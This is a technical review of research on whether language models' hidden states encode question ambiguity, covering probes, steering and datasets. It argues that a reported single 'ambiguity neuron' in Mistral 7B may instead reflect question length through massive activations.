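# Whether language models act on ambiguity that their internal states already represent

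## What it means to represent ambiguity and to act on it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually answer a question even when it could mean several things. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) checked a set of Google searches for multiple correct answers, including "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" Basketball, baseball and ice hockey all have All-Star games, so the most valuable player (MVP) depends on the league. A friend would probably ask which league, but a language model will probably just name a player. Yet several research groups report that a model's internal numbers differ between ambiguous and clear questions before it has produced a word of its answer. If they are right, the model computes something about the ambiguity and then answers as though the question were clear. This raises the question of what would make the answer depend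 on that information.

A model can respond to the MVP question in at least four ways. It can name one player. It can name one player and add that it is assuming the user means the NBA. It can give the winner for each league. Or it can ask a clarifying question, meaning one whose answer would settle which league the user had in mind. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that search the web and write up what they find, uses the similar categories "unaware", "assume" and "ask".

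Researchers disagree about the best response to an ambiguous question. Min and colleagues wanted systems to return every plausible answer, each with a version of the question reworded to fit it. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) proposes asking the user instead. For the MVP question, a short list of leagues and winners is arguably better than asking, because it saves the user a turn. This no longer holds when there are many readings or the task is long.

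### Ambiguity and underspecification

The MVP question is ambiguous, meaning that it has two or more distinct readings that call for different responses. A request is underspecified if it leaves out information needed to respond well, whether or not it has several distinct readings. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) includes a problem that is underspecified but not ambiguous: Janet had some eggs and ate one, so how many does she have now? The only reading is y = x₀ − x₁ with x₁ = 1, and y can't be computed without x₀, the number of eggs at the start. The MVP question is also underspecified, because it leaves out the league. A model can answer it by listing winners by league, but listing every possible number of eggs would not help.

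According to Li and colleagues, ambiguity arises while turning the words into a problem, and underspecification arises afterward, when the resulting problem lacks a value. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends cases like the egg example, where one value is missing, to problems with several missing values. *LHAW* (2026) applies much the same division to long tasks for AI agents.

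Other papers define ambiguity differently. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language itself, and calls a request underspecified only if the request and its context together fail to settle what the user wants done. By that definition, the MVP question typed into the NBA's own website would be ambiguous but well specified. By contrast, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, define their "question ambiguity signal" as an indication that a question is underspecified or contextually incomplete. A result reported as being about ambiguity may therefore be about missing detail.

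There is some evidence that models process the two differently, at least for single words. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, trained small models from scratch on recipes and children's stories in which invented words replaced real ones. Some invented words replaced two unrelated words, as "structalade" did for "structure" and "marmelade". Others replaced two similar words, as "papango" did for "mango" and "papaya". Inside the trained models, context settled which meaning words like "structalade" had, while words like "papango" stayed general. The models were tiny and the words artificial, so the result is only weak evidence about how chatbots handle whole questions, but it is a reason not to treat the two terms as synonyms.

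### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token and passes these vectors, called hidden states, to the next layer. From the last layer's hidden states, the model computes probabilities for the next token, picks one, and repeats the process. So the model has computed hidden states for the whole question before it begins to answer.

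Researchers have to choose which of these numbers to study. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses the hidden state of the last token in the prompt, which gives 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers for each question. Zhang and colleagues instead average the hidden states of all the tokens at a given layer.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on such vectors to predict a property of the input. For ambiguity it has the form

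p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and the constant b is added to that sum. The sigmoid function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) turns the total into p, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the question is ambiguous. A total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for questions labelled ambiguous and low for those labelled clear, and does not change the language model. The probe's accuracy is the share of new questions it classifies correctly.

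*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains that probes are kept linear so that they are simple enough to read what a hidden state encodes without learning the task themselves. A large network trained on the hidden states might learn to detect ambiguity by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the model under study. However, a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, so a low score is weak evidence that the information is absent.

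### Where the labelled questions come from

Much of this research relies on two datasets. AmbigQA (the name of the task, which later papers also use for the data) covers 14,042 search questions. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. When they found more than one, they wrote a minimally edited version of the question for each answer. Over half of the questions in the development and test sets had more than one plausible answer. For the MVP question, one edit is "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?". Zhang and colleagues use the original question as the ambiguous example and one of its edits as the clear example.

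Zhang and Choi (2021) built *SituatedQA* from existing collections of questions to study answers that depend on when or where someone asks. They make a question clear by attaching a phrase such as "as of 2017" or "in Tokyo". For the geographical part, they often took questions that named a place and used software to delete the name.

In both datasets, the clear version is typically the ambiguous one plus some detail, often a year or a name. This makes pairs easier to build, but it also means the two versions differ in more than ambiguity.

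The ambiguity labels are open to dispute. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous by this definition because Tbilisi and Atlanta conflict. AmbigQA's annotators also gave several answers to "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?", but that question doesn't qualify because a peak, a state and a country can all be correct at once. Lee and colleagues found 206 questions in the AmbigQA data that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous but that don't meet their definition.

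### Steering

A probe finds a correlation between hidden states and labels. To test whether a direction in the hidden states affects what the model writes, researchers use steering: they add a chosen vector v to the hidden state while the model runs,

h′ = h + αv

and compare the output with and without the addition. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. If a model that used to name a player now asks about the league, the change in h caused the change in output.

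Researchers usually derive v from two contrasting groups of inputs, and the contrast determines what v represents. Zhang and colleagues contrasted ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained, by refusing or asking for clarification, with clear questions that it had answered. The resulting vector mixes ambiguity with abstention, so adding it could make the model withhold answers for reasons that have little to do with noticing two readings.

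### Three measurements that can come apart

Studies in this area measure a probe's accuracy, the model's recognition (what it answers when asked outright whether a question is ambiguous), or its default behaviour (how it responds to the question with no instruction about ambiguity). They measure different things rather than a single property, "knowing" that a question is ambiguous.

A probe can extract information from a model's hidden states that the model itself may not use. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* cautions that an accurate probe shows that a property is separable at some layer, but not that the model uses that direction. In Zhang and colleagues' results, probes reached 91 to 97% accuracy, but the same three models scored 48 to 60% when given five labelled examples and asked to classify new questions. Guessing would score 50%.

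Models that can recognise ambiguity don't necessarily act on it by default either. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often call a question ambiguous when asked to judge it, but almost never ask for clarification when given only the question. This may partly be because the judging prompt changes the task. Their prompt includes a definition of an ambiguous question, a list of its signs and a request for the possible interpretations. The model computes new hidden states for this extra text, and those may contain information that it never computed for the question alone.

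Asking a clarifying question also doesn't imply that a model has recognized ambiguity. In the same experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, included a clarifying question in 4.9% of its responses to ambiguous questions and 5.4% of its responses to clear ones, so the ambiguity that the annotators had marked didn't prompt its questions.

A direct answer can be the right response to an ambiguous request. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) gives the example "She's from Boston", which could refer to Boston, Georgia, but almost never does. When one reading is much more likely than the others, a clarifying question is a nuisance. The paper also distinguishes uncertainty about what the user means from a lack of knowledge. If a model can't name the winner of any of the 2018 awards, asking which league the user meant won't help it answer.

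### Three explanations of a failure to ask

If the model named a player when it should have asked a clarifying question, the ambiguity signal may have been missing, unused or outweighed. We would expect different experimental results in each case.

A missing signal means that the model doesn't represent the ambiguity at all. This is quite plausible for some AmbigQA questions, where the second reading often becomes apparent only after some research. For example, one question asks when the first Harry Potter film came out. The film premiered on 4 November 2001 and went on general release on 16 November, but a model that doesn't know the premiere date has little basis for a second reading. In that case, probes should do no better than chance once researchers have ruled out giveaways in the wording. Telling the model to ask when in doubt should make it ask more questions about clear and ambiguous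 requests alike, unless the prompt gets it to work out the readings on the spot. Steering might make it more hesitant in general without making it any better at judging when to hesitate. Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) would have to teach the model to detect ambiguity from scratch, and a probe should become more accurate afterwards.

An unused signal is present in the hidden states but has no effect on the output, because later layers don't draw on it. Probes can detect it. A general push towards asking would again make the model ask whether or not the input is ambiguous, though an instruction that mentions ambiguity might lead the model to use the signal. Steering along the probe's direction should have very little effect at moderate strengths. Fine-tuning should take comparatively little training, since it only has to connect an existing signal to the output, and probe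 accuracy should hardly change. In *FinInteract*, a benchmark of ambiguous financial questions, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) propose checking whether probe accuracy changes in a model they fine-tuned to ask, but leave this to future work.

An outweighed signal still affects the output, but less than a learned preference for answering does. Su and Cardie suggest, but did not test, that this preference could come from training that rewards responses human raters find helpful. If raters favour answers, models learn not to voice doubts. In a made-up example, if the preference adds 5 points to answering and the ambiguity adds 2 points to asking, the model answers. An instruction that adds 4 points to asking would make the model ask about the MVP question (6 against 5) but not the NBA version (4 against 5). Modest prompting should therefore raise the clarification rate (the share of responses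 that contain a clarifying question) mainly on ambiguous requests. Steering along the ambiguity direction should shift behaviour gradually as α grows. Fine-tuning that only weakens the preference for answering should be enough to make the model ask, and the effect should carry over to kinds of ambiguity that were not in the training data.

By the same arithmetic, an instruction worth 6 points would change the outcome for both questions, and an experiment that used it could wrongly suggest that the model has no signal. Steering can also mislead. A large enough α can push the hidden state somewhere it never goes by itself, so a change in the output shows that the direction can affect the output, but not that the model's own signal normally does. A better test would be to remove the direction and check whether the model still treats ambiguous and clear questions differently. The explanation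 can also vary by question, since one model could lack the signal for the Harry Potter question and override it for the MVP question.

Probes and steering both require access to a model's internals, which in practice means the model's weights, the numbers that define it, must be public. The developers of the strongest current models keep their weights private, so outside researchers can study only how those models behave. Zhang and colleagues probed models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues tested closed models such as GPT-5 on their financial questions, then probed four open Qwen models of 4 to 35 billion parameters "as a proxy". They note that decoding a signal shows that it is available, not that the model causally uses it. For now, any claim about what a closed frontier model's hidden states contain is an extrapolation from smaller models.

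## Evidence from probes trained on hidden states

An early attempt to find underspecification in hidden states got much weaker results than Zhang and colleagues did two years later. In a master's thesis, *Investigations into Semantic Underspecification in Language Models*, Wildenburg (2023) trained linear probes on every layer of two small models, OPT-125m and the base version of XLNet. The probes had to separate underspecified sentences from more specific versions, such as "Don't spend too much" from "Don't spend too much cash". They were right about 60% of the time, which is significantly better than chance, but not by much. Model size may explain part of this, since OPT-125m has 125 million parameters and the Llama model that Zhang and colleagues probed has 64 times as many.

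Prompting did even worse than the probe. Neither model could identify most kinds of underspecified sentence when prompted, and neither could larger versions of them. So the probe could already extract more information about underspecification than the models' answers showed, although it did not extract much.

### Tests that use output probabilities

Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, moved to larger models and left hidden states aside. Their dataset, DUST, has 2,123 underspecified sentences, each with a more specific counterpart. They measured perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable under the model. For a text of n tokens t₁ … tₙ, the usual definition is

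PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity depends on the model's output probabilities. For example, a model that gave every token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Perplexity can therefore show whether information about underspecification reaches the output.

In the first experiment, the researchers put each pair of DUST sentences into a short text that labelled one sentence as underspecified and the other as more specified. They then swapped the labels and checked which version had the lower perplexity. Mistral 7B favoured the correct labels in 74% of comparisons, Llama 2 in 65%, OPT-13B in 55% and GPT-2 XL in 53%. To check the method, they also had the models match labels to positive and negative sentences, which should be much easier. The models averaged only 75% on this task, so some of the errors on DUST probably come from the method.

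The second experiment tested the models without mentioning underspecification. After "Danny looked at Andrei with a telescope", the continuations "Andrei had a telescope" and "Danny had a telescope" should be about equally likely. After "Danny looked at Andrei, who had a telescope", "Andrei had a telescope" should be much more likely. None of the models showed a significantly smaller preference for one continuation over the other after the ambiguous sentences than after the clear ones.

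Wildenburg and colleagues suggest that the models may settle on one default reading, which would resemble the failure to ask which league the user meant. But the models also did badly on the clear sentences. When no linking phrase joined the sentence to its continuation, only the smaller Llama 2 picked the right continuation significantly more often than chance. A model that can't work out who has the telescope in a clear sentence will fail this test whether or not it represents ambiguity.

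### Search questions and single neurons

The strongest probing results come from Zhang and colleagues, who used questions from AmbigQA and SituatedQA and the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They trained each probe on the average of a question's hidden states at layer 14, using 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions, and tested it on 1,000 of each.

They then looked for the smallest part of h̄ that would do the job. In Llama 3.1 8B, h̄ is a list of 4,096 numbers, and they call each position in the list a neuron. They ranked the positions by the absolute size of the probe's weights, |wᵢ|, and added random noise from a normal distribution to the top k positions. The drop in the probe's accuracy was

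Δ(k) = accuracy without noise − accuracy with noise in the top k positions

Zhang and colleagues tried different values of k and kept the one with the largest drop. This selected position 2070 in Mistral, position 1995 in Gemma, and positions 788, 1384 and 4062 in Llama. They named these "ambiguity-encoding neurons" and trained new probes on these alone.

| Model | Positions kept | AmbigQA, full probe | AmbigQA, kept positions only | SituatedQA, full probe | SituatedQA, kept positions only |
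|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 93.3% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 90.7% | 88.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 95.3% | 92.0% | 97.1% | 96.9% |

The drop in the noise test shows only which positions that probe relied on, because the noise was added to the averaged vector after the model had computed it and the probe's weights stayed fixed. Other positions could carry the same information with smaller weights. Retraining a probe without the chosen positions would better test whether the signal is confined to them.

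The new probes are more impressive because they use only one number per question, which they compare with a threshold. In Gemma, this classified 92% of the AmbigQA questions correctly. The hidden states clearly differ between the two sets of questions, though the difference could just reflect the questions' length.

The result also holds across datasets. The same positions ranked highest for AmbigQA and SituatedQA, and Zhang and colleagues report that probes trained on one dataset generalise well to the other. A quirk of one dataset is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the two datasets could share a quirk, since in both the clear version of a question is usually the ambiguous version with detail added. Zhang and colleagues also ran the small probes on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, which are mostly unambiguous, and the probes classified 89 to 99% of them as clear. This is a useful check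 for false alarms, but it doesn't test whether the probes miss ambiguous questions.

Zhang and colleagues compared their probes with several ways of getting the model itself to judge ambiguity. When they told the models to either answer or ask a clarifying question, and counted asking as a judgement of "ambiguous", accuracy was 50 to 55%. They also had the model rewrite the question more precisely and measured how much its uncertainty fell, which gave 54 to 62%. The probes scored far higher, but they were trained on 800 labelled questions, while the prompts contained a handful of examples at most. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the probes learned how the annotators judged ambiguity. Fine-tuning the models on the same 800 questions would be a fairer comparison.

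The signal appears surprisingly early. The three models have 28 to 32 layers, and probe accuracy levelled off before layer 5 in all of them. At Gemma's single position, it passed 90% by layer 2. A model could plausibly detect a missing year or place name this soon, but it is less likely to have already recalled two release dates for the first Harry Potter film and detected that they differ. The early signal probably reflects missing detail in the question more than the existence of two answers.

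### Where in the sentence the signal appears

Averaging over all the tokens hides which words matter. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) probed individual tokens in variants of "The man saw the woman with the telescope", where either person could have the telescope. Replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" keeps both readings, while replacing it with "dress" keeps the grammar but leaves only one plausible reading, because a dress isn't used for seeing. This comparison is better controlled than adding a year to a question, since both versions are complete sentences of about the same length.

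One study probed Llama 3 and Gemma on 142 variants. Before the first layer, when each token's vector reflects only the token itself, the hidden states did not separate ambiguous from clear variants. By layer 6, probes on the last noun reached 83% accuracy in Llama and 93% in Gemma, and accuracy kept rising in later layers. At the final token of the prompt, accuracy began at 45% in Llama and 55% in Gemma and reached about 90% in late layers.

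Probes on the first noun and first verb levelled off at 60 to 69%. In these models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the hidden state for "saw" can't reflect whether the sentence will end in "telescope" or "dress". The probes must have used other differences between the variants, some of which change the subject ("The mug saw the woman with the telescope"), or relied on one label being more common. So 60 to 69% is a better baseline than 50% for judging the other results, and the probes on the last noun still scored well above it.

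The final token matters most for whether models act on ambiguity, because the model computes the first token of its reply from that position. If a probe can detect the ambiguity there, the information is available when the model starts its reply. Yet when Karamolegkou and colleagues asked the models directly whether sentences were ambiguous, using eight different wordings, Llama 3 averaged 46% and Gemma 53%. These averages cover all 1,097 sentences with grammatical ambiguities or near-ambiguities, not only the telescope variants, so the comparison with the probes is inexact. But the gap is about 40 percentage points, and the choice of sentences seems unlikely to account for all of it.

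The answers suggest two other reasons for the gap. Gemma answered "yes" to nearly everything, which is a problem with how it answers rather than with what it represents. Some of the disagreement is also about what counts as a second reading. Qwen 2.5, another model in the study, called "The man saw the woman with the dress" ambiguous because the woman might be wearing the dress or holding it, while the annotators had counted the sentence as clear. Qwen's answer wasn't entirely wrong, but it missed the point of the contrast.

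Each round of testing also used only about 28 sentences, so one sentence moves the score by 3 or 4 points. All the sentences share a template, and a probe that merely separated optical instruments from other objects would have scored well. The researchers suspect that memorization plays a part, since the original sentence is a textbook example and many variants clustered around it in plots of the hidden states.

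### Where in the network the signal appears

Whether an instruction is clear can depend on context as well as wording. "Put a block next to the tower" becomes ambiguous when there are two towers. In *Instruction Ambiguity in LLM Agents*, a master's thesis from the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, Kaide (2026) studied such cases using a dataset of instructions for building with blocks in a 3D grid. Kaide tested three Qwen3 models (4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and two Gemma 3 models (4 and 12 billion). Each model received the task, the state of the grid, the earlier dialogue and a new instruction. Kaide probed the models at four points: the end of the prompt, the start of the plan, the end of any written reasoning and the end of the output.

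When not explicitly told to report ambiguity, most of the models detected it poorly in their text, often worse than random guessing. Probes trained on the same models' hidden states did much better. Probe accuracy usually peaked in the middle-to-late layers and then fell in the last ones, where the model prepares its next token. Kaide takes this as support for the idea that the aim of producing a valid plan overrides the ambiguity signal.

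That sounds like an outweighed signal, but an unused one could fade in the same way, and a probe can't tell the two apart.

The signal lasted through to the final layer in only one case, when the prompt told Qwen3-14B to report ambiguity. The instruction may have connected the signal to the output. However, a model about to write "this instruction is unclear" must represent those words in its last layer, so the probe may only have detected the coming answer.

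Reasoning in writing before answering helped the models carry out clear instructions, but it did not make ambiguity easier to decode. In Qwen3-14B, probe accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. Kaide concludes that the models used the reasoning to plan rather than to check whether the instruction made sense.

Kaide's label for ambiguity is broader than usual because it also covers instructions that contradict the grid, such as a request to remove a block that isn't there. The agent can't follow such a request, though the request may have only one reading. A probe trained on both ambiguous and impossible instructions could succeed partly by detecting the impossible ones.

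Wang and colleagues also found the signal in the later layers when they probed for ambiguity in financial questions. They could also decode the category of ambiguity, but only for the two categories with enough examples: which entity the question covers and how to define a measure. The category matters because a model could use a signal of ambiguity alone to decide when to ask a clarifying question, but not what to ask about.

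The signal levels off before layer 5 for search questions, appears at the last noun by layer 6 for the telescope sentences, and peaks much later for block-building and finance. Differences in models and token positions may explain part of this variation, but the studies may also be detecting different things. A missing year is visible in the words of a question, while counting towers requires the model to combine an instruction with a description of the grid. A probe trained on one of these tasks may not work on another.

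### Whether ambiguity and underspecification share a signal

Regneri and colleagues give the clearest reason to think there is more than one signal. They started from earlier evidence that models encode ambiguity, including *Where Do LLMs Encode the Knowledge to Assess the Ambiguity?* by Park and Kim (2025), and asked whether models process underspecified words in the same way. For this test they used small models, six-layer versions of GPT-2, trained on texts that kept half the occurrences of the real words alongside the invented ones.

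Their test does not involve a trained probe. Instead, it measures whether context pulls the invented word towards one of its meanings. They took the hidden state at the end of three kinds of sentence:

- x₀, after "This is another structalade, like the other one"
- x₁, after "This is another structalade, like the other marmelade"
- y₁, after "This is another marmelade, like the other one"

They did the same with the second real word, "structure", to get x₂ and y₂. The shift towards the intended meaning is

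shift = ½ [cos(x₁, y₁) − cos(x₀, y₁) + cos(x₂, y₂) − cos(x₀, y₂)]

where cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. If x₀ had a similarity of 0.5 to each real word's sentence and the extra word raised this to 0.7, the shift would be 0.2.

The shift was positive in the middle layers for words like "structalade" and about zero for words like "papango", where adding "papaya" to the sentence did not move the hidden state towards papaya. This suggests that the shift for "structalade" is not just a result of x₁ and y₁ both containing "marmelade", which could bring them together without any change in how the model treats "structalade". The papaya sentences share a word in the same way, so they should have shown a shift too if a shared word were enough.

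Regneri and colleagues acknowledge that the zero result may arise because "mango" and "papaya" are already very similar. The vectors used to choose the word pairs have a cosine of 0.90 for these two words, compared with roughly −0.15 for the pairs behind words like "structalade". If the hidden state for "papango" starts out close to that for "papaya", it has little room to move closer. Alternatively, the model may keep the general meaning because nothing it has to write next depends on choosing between the fruits.

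If the second explanation is right, ambiguous words and general words affect hidden states differently. When a word has two unrelated meanings, the model has to select one, so the word's hidden state in context may contain mostly that meaning, whereas the hidden state of a general word stays general. A probe trained to detect missing detail could then miss a sentence that a person would read in two ways but the model has already resolved to one. This would be a problem for studies like that of Zhang and colleagues, which counts a question as ambiguous if it is underspecified or lacks context in any way. Their probes might work well on "Who won MVP?" and fail on "Yesterday I went to the bank".

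Wildenburg had probed ambiguous and underspecified sentences separately in 2023, with less clear results. Probes did best on sentences with ambiguous grammar, such as "Andrei looked at the green bag with a telescope", and worst on a group made up mostly of sentences that leave information out. Overall, however, accuracy did not differ much between ambiguous sentences and merely underspecified ones. Wildenburg also trained a probe to tell these two groups apart directly, and it was exceptionally accurate. Wildenburg discounted this result because the groups came from different datasets, which the probe had probably learned to recognise.

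A more direct test would be to train a probe on one kind of ambiguity, such as questions with missing years, and apply it to the other, such as sentences with double meanings. If the probe picked out the second kind too, that would be good evidence of a common signal. Zhang and colleagues report transfer between two sets of search questions, which doesn't address this.

### Which kinds of ambiguity researchers have probed

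The best evidence concerns short factual questions that lack a time, place or other detail. Probes work well on these questions in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The evidence also covers block-building instructions and financial questions. Evidence on ambiguous grammar from models of that size is limited to one sentence about a telescope and variants of that sentence. Researchers have also probed for what a speaker intends and for ambiguity in medical questions.

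There is little evidence from probes on other linguistic ambiguities. Wildenburg's probes covered double meanings, unclear pronouns and sentences such as "Danny approached Andrei; Yevgeni, too", but only in two very small models. Karamolegkou and colleagues collected sentences with ambiguous words, as well as pairs that sound alike ("ice cream" and "I scream"), but tested models on them only by prompting.

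Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?*, studied another kind of ambiguity through behaviour alone. If someone attaches an engine to a boxcar and sends "it" to London, "it" could be the engine, the boxcar or the train they now form. The models' output probabilities suggest that they register the new object. After a phrase like "attached the engine to the boxcar and sent the", Qwen 2.5 7B gave the name of the combined object an average probability of 0.19, compared with 0.05 when the verb was "detached". Yet the models were poor at identifying the ambiguity unless the prompt pointed to it. These sentences are therefore good candidates for probing, since the output probabilities hint at information missing from the models' answers.

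None of these studies probed maths problems with a missing value, like the one about Janet's eggs, or open-ended requests such as "write a speech for my sister's wedding". The second gap matters more in practice because people often leave out what they want from a piece of writing. Such requests may also have no fixed list of readings for an annotator to label.

The labels also limit what the probes can show. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the set of correct answers that exist in the world from the subset that a particular model can produce, which tends to be larger for larger models. As with the Harry Potter question, a question can be ambiguous in the world but not for a model that has learned only one of the answers. The search-question labels record ambiguity in the world. If a 7-billion-parameter model has learned only one answer to many of the AmbigQA questions, a probe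 that still classifies them as ambiguous must be detecting something other than competing answers. Researchers could test this by sampling many answers from each model, counting the distinct correct ones, and training a probe to predict that count instead of the annotators' label.

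## Whether the probes detect ambiguity or question length and wording

Zhang and colleagues' probes could have scored above 90% without detecting ambiguity. Training a probe finds whatever difference best separates two groups of examples. If the clear questions were all in capital letters and the ambiguous ones were not, the probe would learn to detect capital letters, and it would also score well on new questions prepared the same way.

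The most obvious difference between ambiguous and clear questions in AmbigQA and SituatedQA is length. Zhang and colleagues give the example "Who was the president in 1989?", which becomes clear with "in Russia" at the end. The MVP question grows from eight words to ten with the addition of "NBA" and "in". The "in" only corrects the grammar of "game 2018", so the clear version also reads less like a search query.

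Some short questions are clear, such as "Who wrote Hamlet?", and some long ones are ambiguous, such as "Which player received the award for most valuable player at the All-Star game held in 2018?" A probe that measured length instead of ambiguity would misclassify both. But paired datasets have relatively few short clear questions, because each clear question was usually made by lengthening an ambiguous one.

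### Massive activations

Averaging hidden states over all the tokens, as Zhang and colleagues did, makes length especially easy to detect because a handful of the numbers in many models' hidden states are enormous, as Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call a number a massive activation if its absolute value is over 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest absolute value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2.

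Massive activations occur in the same few positions of the hidden state whatever the text, and only at a few tokens, usually including the first. Their values also hardly vary. Across 100 long passages, the largest one in Llama 2 7B had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. When Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their means, the model's accuracy on five standard tests went from 68.95% to 68.94%, but it fell to 36.75% when they set the activations to zero. They concluded that massive activations act as constants that the model depends on, much like the b in the formula for a probe.

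Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated this test on more models, including Gemma 7B and the base version of the Mistral model that Zhang and colleagues probed. Mistral's perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 4.99 when they replaced the massive activations with their mean values, but rose to about 26 million when they replaced them with zeros. Perplexity on ordinary text could miss a small effect on how the model handles ambiguous questions, but the result suggests that these activations don't store much information about the text.

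The meaning of the first token doesn't seem to matter either. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave sequences of five random vocabulary tokens to Llama 3.2 1B. The first token still developed massive activations, in one case when it was the Czech word "stejně". In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B inputs from several different tasks. Once the massive activations had appeared, the first token's hidden state was almost the same across all the inputs.

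If the input starts with a beginning-of-sequence token, a special marker that software usually puts before the text, that token's hidden state is identical for every question because hidden states don't reflect later tokens. It therefore can't contain any information about whether the question is ambiguous.

### How an average reveals length

Suppose that one position in the hidden state has a massive activation of size m at the first token and small values at the other tokens. For a question of T tokens, the average at that position is

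h̄ = (m + sum of the values at the other tokens) / T ≈ m / T

If m is 300, the average is about 30 for a question of 10 tokens and about 20 for a question of 15 tokens. A probe that uses only this position and has a threshold of 25 labels a question "ambiguous" when it has fewer than 12 tokens (300 / 12 = 25), almost regardless of its content.

The figure of 300 is made up, but it is about the right size for Mistral 7B. Sun and colleagues measured a massive activation of 7,100 in Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model from the same company, and *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) found that Mixtral's values were roughly ten times Mistral's. The median in Mixtral was 0.3. If the other tokens' values are around that size, they contribute very little to the average compared with the 10 points it loses when five tokens are added.

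### The match in Mistral

Zhang and colleagues' single "ambiguity-encoding neuron" in Mistral 7B is position 2070, the same position where Sun and colleagues report the model's massive activations.

The hidden state has 4,096 positions, so the chance of picking position 2070 at random is about 0.02%. Massive activations appear in Mistral at layer 2 and generally last until close to the end of a model, so they were probably present at layer 14, where Zhang and colleagues trained their main probes. The probe most likely relied on position 2070 because that position's average depends so strongly on the number of tokens.

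This is an inference from comparing the two papers, neither of which draws the connection, and it has some gaps. Sun and colleagues studied earlier releases of Mistral 7B than the one Zhang and colleagues probed. The difference probably doesn't matter much, since Sun and colleagues found that massive activations mostly keep their positions and values when a developer fine-tunes a model for chat.

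Zhang and colleagues also don't say whether their averages include the beginning-of-sequence token. If they left it out, it is less clear which tokens had massive activations. For Mistral, Sun and colleagues list the first token, punctuation and some common words, such as "of". Oh and colleagues found them only at the first punctuation mark. If each question has one such token, lengthening the question still lowers the average, wherever the token is. But if "of" also had a massive activation, adding "as of 2017" to a question could raise the average. The probe would then be detecting a mixture of length and wording, which is no better than length alone as evidence of ambiguity.

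### Llama and Gemma

The evidence for the other two models is circumstantial. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found that in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the beginning-of-sequence token's hidden state is far larger than other tokens' from layer 1 to layer 30. So an average over tokens at layer 14 should depend on length in Llama too. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) notes that the positions with massive activations consistently spike together, so a length signal could plausibly occupy three positions, as Zhang and colleagues' signal does in Llama.

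Owen and colleagues observed massive activations in Gemma 7B only when the input included the beginning-of-sequence token. In most models the first token's hidden state grows, but *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that in Gemma 7B it starts large and the other tokens' hidden states shrink. The same arithmetic could apply to Gemma, but the case is weaker than for Mistral.

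None of this establishes that the massive activations are in hidden-state dimensions 788, 1384 and 4062 in Llama, or 1995 in Gemma. Anyone with a copy of the models could check in a few minutes by running a sentence through each and listing the largest values in the first token's hidden state at layer 14.

### Does length explain the rest of the results?

Some of Zhang and colleagues' other findings make more sense if the probes measure length. They compared the average value of each highly weighted position on ambiguous and clear questions, and their chosen positions had the largest gaps. They took this as a sign that these positions are special, but they measured the gaps in raw units, and a number in the hundreds will produce a large gap when divided by different numbers of tokens. Standard probe training methods also tend to give large weights to positions with large gaps.

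Question length would also explain why the signal appears so early. Oh et al. trace the massive activations in both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to layer 2. The averaging used for the probes divides a constant by the number of tokens, which requires no understanding of the question.

The AmbigQA and SituatedQA probes also share only one of their five positions with the largest weights in each model (2070 in Mistral and 1995 in Gemma). We might expect more overlap if the probes had found a general representation of ambiguity, although probes trained on just 800 questions can differ by chance.

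The main problem with this explanation is that length would have to predict ambiguity extremely well. The probe that used only position 2070 classified 90.3% of the AmbigQA questions correctly. If it measured only length, then counting tokens and applying a threshold should also classify about 90% correctly. That would be hard to achieve, because many edits add only a few words and questions vary in length for many other reasons. If counting tokens got only 70% right, position 2070 would have to contain other information too.

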